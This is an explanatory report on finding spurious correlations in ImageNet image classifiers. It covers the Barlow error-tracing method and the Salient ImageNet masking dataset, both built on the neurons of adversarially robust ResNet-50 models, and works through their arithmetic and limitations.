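# Finding spurious correlations in image classifiers with the features of adversarially robust models

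## Spurious features, robust models and three ways to see what a neuron detects

An image classifier assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. Much of the research on image classifiers uses ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes (such as dog breeds, kitchen tools and fungi), about 1,300 training photographs per class and another 50 per class for validation. A neural network trained on ImageNet receives labelled photographs but no definitions of the classes, so it learns whatever visual patterns help predict the labels, including patterns in the object's surroundings. Since 2020, researchers have developed related methods for finding these surrounding patterns across a whole dataset. They take a network trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input, make pictures of what its internal neurons detect, and ask people whether each picture shows the object or something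 beside it.

People tend to photograph plates with food on them, so a network can learn to recognise a plate partly by the food. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, use this as their example of a spurious correlation, since a network should also recognise an empty plate. Real networks do seem to rely on this cue. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) took 65 photographs of plates and added random noise to the region of one cue beside the plate, evidently the food. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, fell by 32.3 percentage points, or 21 of the 65 photographs.

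Singla and Feizi call a visual pattern a core feature of a class if it is always part of the object, and a spurious feature if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it. For example, fur is a core feature for "otter", and fingers are a spurious feature for "band aid". They first told the crowd workers who did their labelling that a spurious feature is something you could remove without changing what the object is. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for dogs, because you can still recognise a dog without seeing its legs. Singla and Feizi fixed this by asking whether the pattern is part of the object.

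There is also a formal version. Write $L$ for the label, $C$ for the core features and $S$ for the spurious ones. Then

$$P(L, S \mid C) = P(L \mid C)\,P(S \mid C),$$

which means that once you know the core features, the spurious ones carry no further information about the label. (If you can see the whole plate, the food adds nothing.) Singla and Feizi describe even this as incomplete, since real photographs may contain other confounding factors that the formula ignores.

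A spurious feature can still be useful evidence. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) describes a matchstick whose flame is so bright that it hides the stick. The flame isn't part of the matchstick, but it is a decent reason to think one is there. The more worrying spurious features are the harmful ones, which make the model predict the class when the object isn't in the image.

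### Why nobody can simply list the cues

The same pattern can be core for one class and spurious for another. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) shows that neuron 595 in its network responds to flowers, which are core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly", where they are just what the butterfly is sitting on. Water is likewise spurious for "otter" but core for "lakeshore". Singla and colleagues found a neuron for what looks like mountains that is spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". Each neuron therefore has to be judged separately for each class, and a ResNet-50 with 2,048 neurons in the relevant layer and 1,000 classes has about two million such pairs.

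Test accuracy does little to reveal spurious features, because the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs. If food accompanies plates in one set, it accompanies them in the other, so a network that relies on food to recognize plates still scores well. Its errors appear when the surroundings change. Singla and colleagues recount a case from 2018 in which a network built to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. It identified the hospital almost perfectly but detected pneumonia poorly in scans from new hospitals.

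The older approach relied on people to think of suspicious cues in advance, so it missed any cue that no one suspected. If someone guessed that a network identifies cows by green pasture, someone else had to label the pasture in thousands of images, and the team might then have to collect photographs of cows on beaches to test the guess. This is tedious but possible for one class, and impractical for 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. Wang and colleagues point out that people cannot take in a million images at once, or even a thousand, and that the patterns people would think of may not be the ones a network uses.

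A list of candidate cues extracted automatically from a network would help, because people would then only have to judge each candidate by eye. The last layers of a classifier come close to providing such a list.

### How a class score adds up

A ResNet-50 works in two stages that are easy to pull apart. Many layers of computation turn the photograph into 2,048 numbers, and one simple final layer turns those numbers into 1,000 class scores. Each of the 2,048 numbers is a neural feature, the output of one neuron in the last layer before the scores. The score for a class, called its logit, is a weighted sum of the neural features plus a constant:

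$$z_c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_{c,j}\, r_j(x) + b_c$$

Here $x$ is the image, $r_j(x)$ is how strongly neuron $j$ responds to it, $w_{c,j}$ is the weight of neuron $j$ in the logit for class $c$, and $b_c$ is the constant term. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

Imagine a tiny network with three neural features and two classes. All of these numbers are invented.

| | Round rim | Food | Clear glass | Constant |
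|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for "plate" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Weights for "Petri dish" | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Response to a full plate | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0 | |
| Response to an empty plate | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | |

For the full plate, the "plate" logit is 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 1.4 − 0.5 = 2.8, and the "Petri dish" logit is only 0.4. The network correctly predicts "plate", but food contributes 2.1 of the 2.8 points. For the empty plate, the "plate" logit drops to 1.3 and the "Petri dish" logit rises to 1.75, so the network wrongly predicts "Petri dish", even though the rim is easier to see than before.

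Once you know that the second neuron detects food, you can see the problem in the weights, but in a real network the columns aren't labelled. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) cite work by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who visualised neurons in this layer of an ordinary network and could not match them to meaningful concepts. The methods here avoid this difficulty by using adversarially robust networks instead.

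### Training against the worst small change

A standard model, meaning a network that has learned in the ordinary way, has a well-known weakness. Someone who knows its weights can alter a photograph so slightly that no person would notice, and the network will confidently give a wrong label. Adversarial training is a defence. During training, it shows the network the most damaging small alterations of each image and teaches it to get those right too. The result is a robust model. Singla and colleagues, whose method goes by the name Barlow, write the objective like this:

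$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \rho} \ell\big(h_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\right]$$

In this formula, $(x, y)$ is a training image and its correct label, and $x'$ is an altered copy of the image. The network $h$, with adjustable numbers $\theta$, processes the altered copy, and the loss $\ell$ measures how bad its answer is. The distance between copy and original, $\|x'-x\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The radius $\rho$ caps that distance, so the allowed copies fill a ball around the original, called an $\ell_2$ ball. The maximum inside the brackets is the highest loss on any copy in the ball. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over images from the training data $D$, and the minimum over $\theta$ means that training adjusts the network to make the average as small as possible. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes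 ordinary training.

Barlow and Salient ImageNet both use $\rho = 3$, which is a small distance. A photograph at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour channels, has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and the change spreads evenly over them, a distance of 3 changes each value by less than 0.008, or about two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

No one can find the exact worst copy, so the training procedure approximates it. Engstrom and colleagues start from a random alteration, take seven steps of size 0.5 in whichever direction raises the loss while staying inside the ball, and then update the network on the result. This training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Their robust ResNet-50 labelled 57.90% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 76.13% for a standard one. Under attack at radius 3, the robust model got 35.16% right and the standard one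 0.13%. Few people would want to deploy a classifier that loses 18 points on ordinary photographs, but Barlow and its successors use the robust model to study data and other networks. Whether it can stand in for those other networks is a separate question.

Adversarial training pushes a model to stop using patterns too faint for people to see, but not to stop using visible cues such as food, water or flowers. An alteration of length 3 is too small to remove the food from a plate, for example. This helps in finding spurious features, because a cue that the robust model had unlearned would not show up in its neurons.

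### Three pictures of one neuron

The simplest way to find out what a neuron detects is to run the photographs of a class through the robust model, sort them by the neuron's activation $r_j(x)$ and look at the top few. Barlow shows six and Salient ImageNet shows five. The common element is often obvious, though the images often share more than one thing. Singla and colleagues print a row of photographs that all contain sky, water and ground, and you can't tell from the photographs alone which of the three the neuron responds to.

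A heatmap narrows this down by showing where in the image the response comes from. Just before the 2,048 numbers, a ResNet-50 has 2,048 small grids, one for each neuron, each with 7 by 7 cells at the usual input size. The network then averages each grid into a single number (global average pooling), which discards the location, so the heatmap is made from the grid instead. Rescaling the values in neuron $j$'s grid to run from 0 to 1 and enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph gives the neural activation map. The heatmap is this map laid over the photograph, with high values coloured red. In the sky, water and ground case, the red falls on the ground.

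Heatmaps are coarse, since one cell of the grid corresponds to a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels. Because of the rescaling, every heatmap has a red area, even for an image that barely activates the neuron, so it makes sense to draw them for the most activating images. Heatmaps also cannot separate things that overlap. In Singla and Feizi's photograph of a cougar behind wires, the red covers both the animal and the wires.

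For cases like this there is the feature attack, which changes the image to make the neuron respond more strongly and lets you see what appears. It works by gradient ascent:

1. Compute the gradient of $r_j$ with respect to the pixels, that is, how much the neuron's output would rise if each pixel value went up a little.
2. Move all the pixels a small step in that direction.
3. If the image has drifted further from the original than a fixed budget allows, pull it back to the limit.
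4. Repeat.

Barlow runs the feature attack with a step size of 1, a budget of 500 and 500 iterations. On the cougar photograph, the attack amplifies the wires, which shows that the neuron detects wires. Singla and colleagues also give an example with monkeys, where the heatmap highlights the body in one picture, the tail in another and the face in a third. The feature attack amplifies the limbs and tail.

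The budget of 500 probably has no effect at these settings, because two images of 224 by 224 pixels can be at most about 388 apart if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The size and number of the steps determine how far the image changes, and these differ between papers. Singla and Feizi, for example, take 25 steps of size 40. Feature attacks from different papers are therefore not quite comparable, though they are only meant to make the cue visible to a person, and nobody measures anything from them.

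Singla and Feizi warn that, even with both the heatmap and the attack, their approach may miss signals with no particular location in the image, such as gender and race.

### Why the ascent gives pictures on one network and noise on another

You can run the same gradient ascent on a standard model. The neuron's output rises easily, but the image usually looks almost unchanged or fills with patterns that mean nothing to a person. The results differ from those of a robust model because the two networks have learned to respond to different things.

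*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a toy problem. A classifier must distinguish two classes, +1 and −1, using one strong input and many weak ones. The strong input equals the correct class 95% of the time. Each weak input is almost pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the correct class. If there are 10,000 weak inputs, each shifted by 0.03, any one of them is nearly worthless, but averaging them all reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, a third of the shift. A classifier that uses only this average is right more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training will favour it over the strong input.

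An adversary who can move every input by up to 0.06 can make all 10,000 weak inputs favor the wrong class on average, and the accurate classifier is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong input, with its values of +1 and −1, hardly changes, so a classifier that relies on it alone is 95% accurate with or without the adversary. Adversarial training leads to this kind of classifier. The authors prove that the conflict between ordinary accuracy and robustness is unavoidable in this setting: any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

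Gradient ascent on the averaging classifier nudges thousands of inputs by a hair each. In an image, that looks like static. On the robust classifier the only way to raise the score is to change the strong input, and a person can see that happen. Roughly the same thing seems to go on in real networks. For a small radius, the worst loss in the ball is about

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \rho\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_2,$$

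where $\delta$ is the alteration and $\nabla_x \ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. So adversarial training acts like ordinary training with a penalty on steep gradients. It flattens the directions in which an invisible change has a large effect, and what remains are directions that take a substantial, visible change. Tsipras and colleagues add an argument from human vision: people don't react to such small alterations either, so a network that ignores them has one more thing in common with us.

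However, the training objective constrains the loss, which depends on all the neurons together. It does not guarantee that each neuron will be stable or have a meaning that a person could name, so the evidence for those properties comes from experiments.

Tsipras and colleagues looked at gradients of the loss on handwritten digits, small colour images and a cut-down ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object for robust models, but looked like noise for standard models. They called these gradient experiments "only exploratory". They then altered images by much more than the training radius (a distance of 40 on the cut-down ImageNet, after training at 1). The altered images often looked like members of another class for robust models, but like noisy versions of the original for standard models.

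Engstrom and colleagues moved from studying the loss to studying individual neurons, the most important step for this report. They picked neurons in the last layer before the scores and altered images to maximise each neuron's activation directly. They didn't use smoothing or the other tricks that normally make such pictures presentable, because those tricks make it hard to know how much of the picture comes from the network. Robust models produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs. The same neuron gave the same pattern whether the starting point was a photograph or random noise, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most strongly, so it wasn't a product of the optimisation alone. On standard models the results were mostly unintelligible.

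A second experiment in the same paper altered one photograph until its neural features in the model's final layer nearly matched those of a completely different photograph. The altered image still looked like the first photograph when the model was standard, but came to resemble the second when the model was robust. Neurons in a standard model therefore can't be treated as detectors of visible things, because they can respond as if the picture showed a scene that isn't there.

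Most of this evidence consists of pictures that the researchers judged convincing by eye. A review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), made the same criticism of the broader idea that robust models see as people do, and called for a proper study. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2023) used a standard measure of perceptual similarity to compare the gradients of robust models with an independent estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of real images. The match improved as robustness rose, peaked at an intermediate level and then got worse. On small ImageNet images, excessively robust models lost both accuracy and alignment with that estimate. This result concerns the gradients of whole models, not single neurons, but it suggests that training with a radius much larger than 3 would not automatically give clearer pictures.

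## Barlow: tracing a classifier's errors to visible features

There are about two million pairs of a neuron and a class, so someone has to choose which ones to show people. Singla and colleagues' method, Barlow, chooses them using the classifier's mistakes. It takes the photographs of one class, marks the ones the classifier gets wrong, and searches for a neuron whose response helps separate them from the ones it gets right. People then only need to look at pictures of what that neuron responds to. Barlow is named after the perceptual psychologist Horace Barlow and is based partly on fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to trace a breakdown to its possible causes.

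Barlow outputs a short rule about when errors become more common. For a traffic light detector, the rule might be that the error rate is 20% higher in rain and low light. Singla and colleagues intend such rules only to give engineers a few patterns they can act on, and the rules won't predict exactly which photographs will fail.

### From a pile of errors to a short rule

Two networks are involved. One is the classifier under inspection, which can be any image classifier. The other is a robust ResNet-50, which only supplies the features. The procedure goes like this:

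1. Run every photograph through the robust model and record its 2,048 neural features.
2. Run the same photographs through the classifier under inspection and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Put the photographs into groups, either by label or by prediction.
4. Within a group, keep the 20 neural features that have the highest mutual information with failure.
5. Fit a small decision tree that uses these features to separate failures from successes.
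6. Report the branches of the tree where errors are both frequent and numerous.

The label group for "goldfish" contains all the photographs that ImageNet labels as goldfish, so its errors are goldfish that the classifier missed (false negatives). The prediction group contains all the photographs that the classifier predicted to be goldfish, so its errors are photographs of other things (false positives). An engineer could also use other groups, such as two classes that the classifier often confuses.

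Mutual information measures how much one quantity reduces your uncertainty about another. If $E$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

$$I(E; r_j) = H(E) - H(E \mid r_j),$$

where $H(E)$ is the uncertainty about whether the classifier fails, in bits, and $H(E \mid r_j)$ is the uncertainty that remains once you know the response of neuron $j$. Barlow scores each neuron separately, so it can discard a neuron that matters only in combination with another one.

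A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one neural feature with a threshold. Every photograph ends up in exactly one final branch, called a leaf. Singla and colleagues allow at most three questions in a row, so the tree has at most eight leaves. A bigger tree would separate the errors better, but they keep it small, citing psychological research on how few pieces of information people can hold in mind at once.

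### Purses without buckles

To decide which leaves to report, Barlow uses two numbers. For a group of photographs $S$ and a leaf $C$ within it, they are

$$\text{ER}(C) = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{photographs in } C}, \qquad \text{EC}(C) = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{errors in } S}.$$

ER is the error rate in the leaf, and BER, the base error rate, is the error rate in the whole group. EC, the error coverage, is the share of the group's errors that fall in the leaf. A leaf with only two photographs, both misclassified, has an error rate of 100% but covers almost none of the group's errors.

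Singla and colleagues work through an example with a standard ResNet-50 and the group of all training photographs labeled "purse". The base error rate is 30.85%. The tree splits the group once, by whether neuron 1456 responds below 0.3641. The heatmaps and feature attacks for this neuron suggest that it responds to buckles. The leaf with the weak responses has an error rate of 41.79% and contains 64.09% of all the errors.

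These numbers determine the other leaf too. The weak-buckle leaf must contain 0.3085 × 0.6409 / 0.4179 = 0.473 of the photographs, which leaves 0.527 of the photographs and 0.3591 of the errors for the other one. Its error rate is therefore 0.3085 × 0.3591 / 0.527 = 0.210. The published rates fit a class of 1,300 photographs so well that you can put whole numbers to them:

| Response of the buckle neuron | Photographs | Errors | Error rate | Share of errors |
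|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3641 | 615 | 257 | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| 0.3641 or above | 685 | 144 | 21.0% | 35.9% |
| All purses | 1,300 | 401 | 30.8% | 100% |

Singla and colleagues report this as an increase of 10.94 percentage points because they compare the leaf with the whole class. The error rate is roughly double that of the purses on the other side of the threshold. Still, the classifier gets 358 of the 615 weak-buckle purses right. Splitting the purses by the buckle feature lowers the uncertainty about failure only from 0.89 bits to 0.85, so most of what makes a purse hard to recognise must be something other than the buckle.

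The usual scores for a decision tree would miss this result completely. Neither leaf has an error rate above one half, so a tree used as a predictor would forecast success for every purse and catch none of the errors. Singla and colleagues define a different score, the average leaf error rate (ALER), which weights each leaf's error rate by its error coverage:

$$\text{ALER} = \sum_{l} \text{ER}(C_l) \times \text{EC}(C_l)$$

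For the purses this gives 0.4179 × 0.6409 + 0.2102 × 0.3591 = 0.2678 + 0.0755 = 0.3433, which is the published value. Singla and colleagues call the two products the importance values of the leaves, and Barlow ranks leaves by them. Because the coverages add up to 1, ALER is a weighted average, so at least one leaf must have an error rate at least as high as the ALER.

What matters is how far ALER rises above the base error rate. A little algebra shows where the difference comes from:

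$$\text{ALER} - \text{BER} = \frac{1}{\text{BER}} \sum_l \frac{|C_l|}{|S|}\,\big(\text{ER}(C_l) - \text{BER}\big)^2$$

Here $|C_l|/|S|$ is the leaf's share of the photographs. The difference is zero if all the leaves have the same error rate, and grows as the rates spread apart. For the purses it is 0.0348.

### Parts of the object and things beside it

A buckle is part of the purse, so Singla and colleagues call it an overemphasised feature rather than a spurious one. The classifier relies on such a feature so heavily that it fails when the feature is missing. In an extreme case, about a third of the baseball photographs barely activate a neuron for the stitching, and these contain 97% of the errors. The same arithmetic as before gives an error rate of 30% for these photographs and about 0.5% for the others.

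In other classes, errors are linked to the object's surroundings. When a neuron for greenery responds weakly, the error rate for "monastery" rises from 39% to 63%. When a neuron for water responds strongly, the error rate for "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, rises from 66% to 76%. Singla and colleagues include the maillot rule as an example, although it falls just short of the 10-point increase they require in their automated tests.

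Barlow can't tell the two kinds of failure apart, so a person has to judge from the pictures. The judgement matters because the remedies differ. Singla and colleagues suggest adding photographs with more varied backgrounds for the monastery, and masking the buckle in the training photographs for the purse, so that the classifier has to learn from the rest of the bag.

The paper prints 44 of these rules, half for the standard ResNet-50 and half for a robust one. Most of the features are parts of the object, such as the handle of a pitcher, the trigger of a rifle or the nose of a dog. Only a handful are clearly part of the surroundings, including greenery, water and the window beside a seat belt. The researchers chose the examples, so the proportions may not hold for ImageNet as a whole, but a search that starts from errors evidently finds many features that aren't spurious.

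### Ridgebacks and their collars

Prediction groups produce rules about false positives. Of the photographs that the standard ResNet-50 calls a Rhodesian ridgeback (a breed of dog), 20.9% show something else. The error rate is 31.8% among the photographs for which a neuron that appears to detect dog collars responds below 1.3779, and these account for 45.6% of the group's errors. In the remaining photographs, the error rate works out at 16.3%. A collar isn't part of the dog, so this is a spurious feature, and Singla and colleagues suggest adding ridgebacks without collars to the training data.

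The published rates imply that the collar neuron responds strongly in about 74% of the correct predictions and 54% of the wrong ones. A classifier that ignored collars could produce the same numbers, so they don't establish that this one uses the collar to recognise the breed. This could happen if a classifier judged by the coat alone and ridgebacks in ImageNet wore collars more often than the animals it confuses them with. A photograph without a collar would then be less likely to show a ridgeback, so the error rate would be higher among such photographs even though the collar had no effect on any prediction.

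The purse example has a similar problem. Purses without a visible buckle may also be softer, or partly hidden by an arm, and any of these could cause the errors. Singla and colleagues describe the features as correlated with failure, not as its causes, and leave causal studies to future work. To establish a cause, you have to change the image and see whether the prediction changes, as Singla and Feizi did when they added noise to the food beside the plates.

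Another limitation is that the collar neuron belongs to a separate robust model, and the standard ResNet-50 may have nothing like it. Singla and colleagues say that in this case the features are best understood as attributes of the data, which the inspected classifier may or may not use.

### How many classes have such a rule

Singla and colleagues also ran Barlow on all 1,000 classes without human judges. For each class, they took the leaf with the highest importance value and counted it as valid if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the base rate and it contained more than 20% of the errors. The table gives the share of classes with a valid leaf.

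| Classifier under inspection | Depth of tree | Grouped by label | Grouped by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 1 | 59.6% | 21.1% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 3 | 90.0% | 64.9% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 1 | 97.7% | 78.7% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 3 | 89.9% | 80.4% |

So a single question about a single neuron is enough to explain errors in about 600 of the 1,000 classes for the standard classifier, with images grouped by label. False positives are much harder to explain this way. Barlow does better on the robust classifier, as expected, because the features come from a robust model. The robust classifier also makes more mistakes, but Singla and colleagues find that its ALER exceeds the base error rate by more than the standard classifier's does, even among classes with similar base error rates.

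With label grouping, the robust classifier has fewer valid leaves at depth 3 than at depth 1, probably because a deeper tree divides the errors among more leaves and the top leaf sometimes gets less than 20% of them. ALER can't fall when you split a leaf further and measure on the same photographs, because splitting can only spread the error rates more. Singla and colleagues report that deeper trees score significantly better, but the definition of ALER guarantees at least part of that improvement.

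Barlow calculates error rates on the same photographs it used to fit the tree. This hardly matters for the purses, because a difference of 21 points across 1,300 photographs is about eight standard errors. But in a class with a base error rate of 5%, or 65 errors, a valid leaf needs only 14 errors among, say, 90 photographs, and a search through thousands of neurons and many thresholds could find some such leaves by luck. Testing the rules on photographs that the search had not used would show how many of them still predict a higher error rate.

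The photographs also come from ImageNet's training set, which Singla and colleagues chose because the validation set has too few images per class to divide into leaves. But the classifier was trained on these images, so its errors on them may differ from its errors on new ones.

### Fourteen practitioners

A rule is only useful if an engineer can understand it. To test whether engineers could understand the rules, Singla and colleagues used four company mailing lists to recruit 14 people at Microsoft who had applied machine learning to images. Five were machine learning engineers, four were researchers, three were data scientists and two were applied scientists. Nine had more than five years of experience.

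Each session lasted an hour. Participants imagined that their team was about to deploy a robust ResNet-50 and wanted to know where it fails. Each participant looked at two groups of photographs, each with a decision tree of depth 2. For every node of the tree, they could see the error rate, the coverage, the photographs and the pictures of the neuron used for the split. The first group was one of five, including "seat belt" and "tiger cat", whose neurons crowd workers had rated as easy to describe. The second was chosen at random.

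All 14 could describe the features of at least one group, and ten could do so for both. The other four had trouble with neurons that seemed to detect two things at once, such as sky and wires, or couldn't see how a stronger or weaker response changed what was in the picture. They wanted more than five example images.

Participants also spotted features that looked wrong for the task. One noticed what seemed to be a hair detector in the tree for seat belts. Another suspected that the model recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or on clean backgrounds. When asked what they would do about the errors, participants most often proposed collecting more data (15 times across the groups they inspected), followed by changing the model's architecture (12 times). They suggested correcting labels and warning users about the errors nine times each, and not deploying the model six times.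 All 14 agreed in a private survey at the end that they had learned something new.

This is encouraging, but the study was small, and its participants all worked at the company where the research took place. Even if you treat them as a random sample of practitioners, ten successes out of 14 are compatible with a true success rate from about 45% to 88%. The participants also worked with a robust classifier, for which Barlow finds rules more easily than for the standard classifiers people would normally deploy. No one did the same task with a simpler tool, such as a page of random errors, so the study can't show how much Barlow contributed.

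Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, point out a more basic gap in the study, which is that the participants' explanations were never checked for correctness. They checked explanations in their own study, using two later methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, which also find groups of photographs that have many errors and seem to have something in common. Fifteen computer science students looked at such groups and described where an object detector fails. The researchers then found photographs that matched each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the class as a whole.

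Of the 136 checkable descriptions, 70 (51%) were correct. The share correct was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for randomly chosen errors. A description that fitted more of the images in its group was no more likely to be correct. Three people viewed each group, and for 30% of the groups produced by Domino and PlaneSpot, all three wrote different explanations.

Barlow wasn't part of that test. One advantage of Barlow is that its leaf contains every photograph in the group on one side of a threshold, including those the model classified correctly, so the error rate for "neuron 1456 responds weakly" can be counted directly. The risky step is inferring from the weak response that the purse has no buckle. Singla and colleagues inspected a few random errors from the leaf and saw no buckles. A proper check would require sorting the purses by eye into those with and without buckles and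 comparing the error rates.

### Cues that never cause a mistake

Singla, who led the work on Barlow, and Feizi raise what is probably the most serious objection to the method. A classifier can get every photograph of a class right because of a spurious feature, which leaves Barlow no errors to work with. Suppose all 1,300 plates in a dataset have food on them and the classifier recognises them all by the food. There is no uncertainty about failure, so $H(E)$ is zero, the mutual information is zero for every neuron, and the tree has nothing to split. If 40 of the plates were empty and the classifier missed them, the food neuron would probably rank first.

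Barlow can therefore find a spurious feature only if the dataset contains enough images where the feature or the class appears without the other. The more reliably a cue accompanies the class, the more useful it is for classifying the training images, but the harder it is for Barlow to find. Singla and Feizi avoid this problem in Salient ImageNet by choosing neurons without using the classifier's errors.

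Harmful spurious features trigger a class when its object is absent. In a prediction group, such a feature would appear as a rule that false positives become more common when the neuron responds strongly. In all 22 rules that Singla and colleagues print for prediction groups, errors instead increase when the feature is weak. ImageNet may have too few photographs of the cue without the object, or those photographs may get lost among other false positives. Either way, the published examples provide little evidence about classifiers that a cue can fool.

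### Later methods describe errors in words

Research on grouping a classifier's errors has since moved away from the neurons of robust models. *PRIME* (2023), from the University of Maryland, tags each image with words for what it contains, then checks how the classifier behaves when combinations of tags are present or absent, so nobody has to interpret a neuron. *LADDER* (2024), which uses a language model to propose explanations for errors, places Barlow among early methods "lacking comprehensive evaluation". *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) to convert the test images into numerical codes. It subtracts each class's average code, to shift attention from the object to its surroundings, and clusters the results. A vision-language model then describes each cluster in five words.

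Words are easier to understand than feature attacks, but they come from a second model that may have little to do with how the classifier works. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of methods that use language models, and it applies equally to Barlow's separate robust network. They use a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. This lets them change one concept and measure the effect on the prediction, a causal test that Barlow lacks. However, their method requires concept labels and a classifier of this kind trained on them. They compare it with Domino and four other methods, but not with Barlow.

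One of their datasets, Waterbirds, pairs land birds with land backgrounds and water birds with water, so a land bird in front of water should be hard to classify, but their model gets about 80% of those birds right. In one cluster, the errors came from the lake background combined with a wrong prediction that the bird was medium-sized, since medium-sized birds in this dataset are nearly always water birds. A tree of depth 2 or 3 could express such a combination, but the Barlow rules that Singla and colleagues print each involve only one neuron.

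The objection about missing errors also applies to the newer method. Konforti and colleagues cluster only the images that the classifier gets wrong, so a background that always led it to the right answer would not appear in any cluster.

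## Salient ImageNet: labelling features and adding noise to image regions

A cue that always leads to the right answer can't be found by looking at a classifier's errors. In Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi instead rank the robust model's neurons by how much each one adds to the logit of a class. They ask people whether the top five neurons for that class respond to the object or to something beside it. They then use the labelled neurons to mark regions in thousands of photographs, and add noise to those regions to see whether ordinary classifiers depend on them.

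### Ranking neurons by what they add to the score

For each class $c$, Singla and Feizi take the training photographs that the robust ResNet-50 assigns to that class, correctly or not, and average each neuron's response over them. Multiplying this average, $\bar r_{c,j}$, by the neuron's weight gives its feature importance:

$$\text{IV}_{c,j} = w_{c,j}\,\bar r_{c,j}$$

The 2,048 importance values and the constant $b_c$ add up to the average logit for the class, so each value is one neuron's average contribution to the logit.

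Take the invented three-neuron network from earlier, and suppose that every plate in the dataset has food on it.

| | Round rim | Food | Clear glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for "plate" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Average response | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Importance for "plate" | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0 |

With the constant of −0.5, the average logit is 2.7. Food ranks first and would still do so if the network classified every plate correctly, which is the case that Barlow misses.

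The ranking can miss strong but rare cues. A cue that adds 5 points to the logit but appears in only 2% of the photographs has an importance of 0.1, so it probably won't reach the top five. A neuron can also rank high but have little effect on which class the model picks, because it may add nearly as much to a competing class's score. The rim adds 1.4 points to "plate" but also 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 points to "Petri dish", so it separates the two by only 0.35.

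### From 1,160 labels to 52,521 photographs

Singla and Feizi applied this to 232 classes. They picked the classes on which a standard or a robust ResNet-50 had its highest and lowest accuracy, so the sample leaves out many classes with intermediate accuracy, and its proportions may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

Five neurons were examined for each of 232 classes, giving 1,160 pairs of class and neuron. For each pair, five crowd workers voted on whether the neuron's pictures showed the main object, a separate object or the background. They judged 160 pairs (14%), from 93 classes, to be spurious. Spurious features appeared at least 19 times at each rank, and more often at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three. Examining more than five neurons per class would therefore probably reveal more spurious features, and the other 139 classes may have some too.

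For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", the workers judged all five neurons spurious. The robust model seems to recognise a space bar mostly by other things in the picture, which makes sense because photos of a space bar usually show the rest of the keyboard too. Some cues are shared by two classes, which may explain why a classifier confuses them. Food is a cue for both "plate" and "ice cream", and tree branches are a cue for both the titi (a monkey) and the junco (a bird).

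For each pair, Singla and Feizi took the 65 photographs of the class that activated the neuron most strongly, about 5% of the class, and kept the neural activation map of each one as a mask. The masks are soft, meaning that each pixel has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being simply in or out. This saved most of the labour, because people had to look at only five photographs per neuron to get masks for 65. In a separate check, crowd workers agreed for 152 of the 160 spurious features that the maps still highlighted the same thing. The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet, has 75,400 masks on 52,521 different photographs, because one photograph can be in the top 65 for several neurons.

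### Adding noise to part of a photograph

With the masks, you can test any image classifier, including ones that had no part in making them. The test adds random noise to the masked region and counts how many photographs the classifier still gets right. The altered photograph is

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m),$$

where $z$ contains a random number for every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mask is $m$, the symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the strength. Singla and Feizi mostly use $\sigma = 0.25$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of about 64 brightness steps out of 256 where the mask is 1, and about 6 steps where it is 0.1. You can still see what is in the picture, so a person's answer shouldn't change.

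Each published drop in accuracy comes from only 65 photographs, so the two decimal places overstate its precision. The drop of 41.54 percentage points for the top-ranked neuron of "band aid", which is spurious, means that a standard ResNet-50 got 27 fewer photographs right. For the five spurious features of "space bar", the losses are 30, 24, 19, 10 and 16 photographs.

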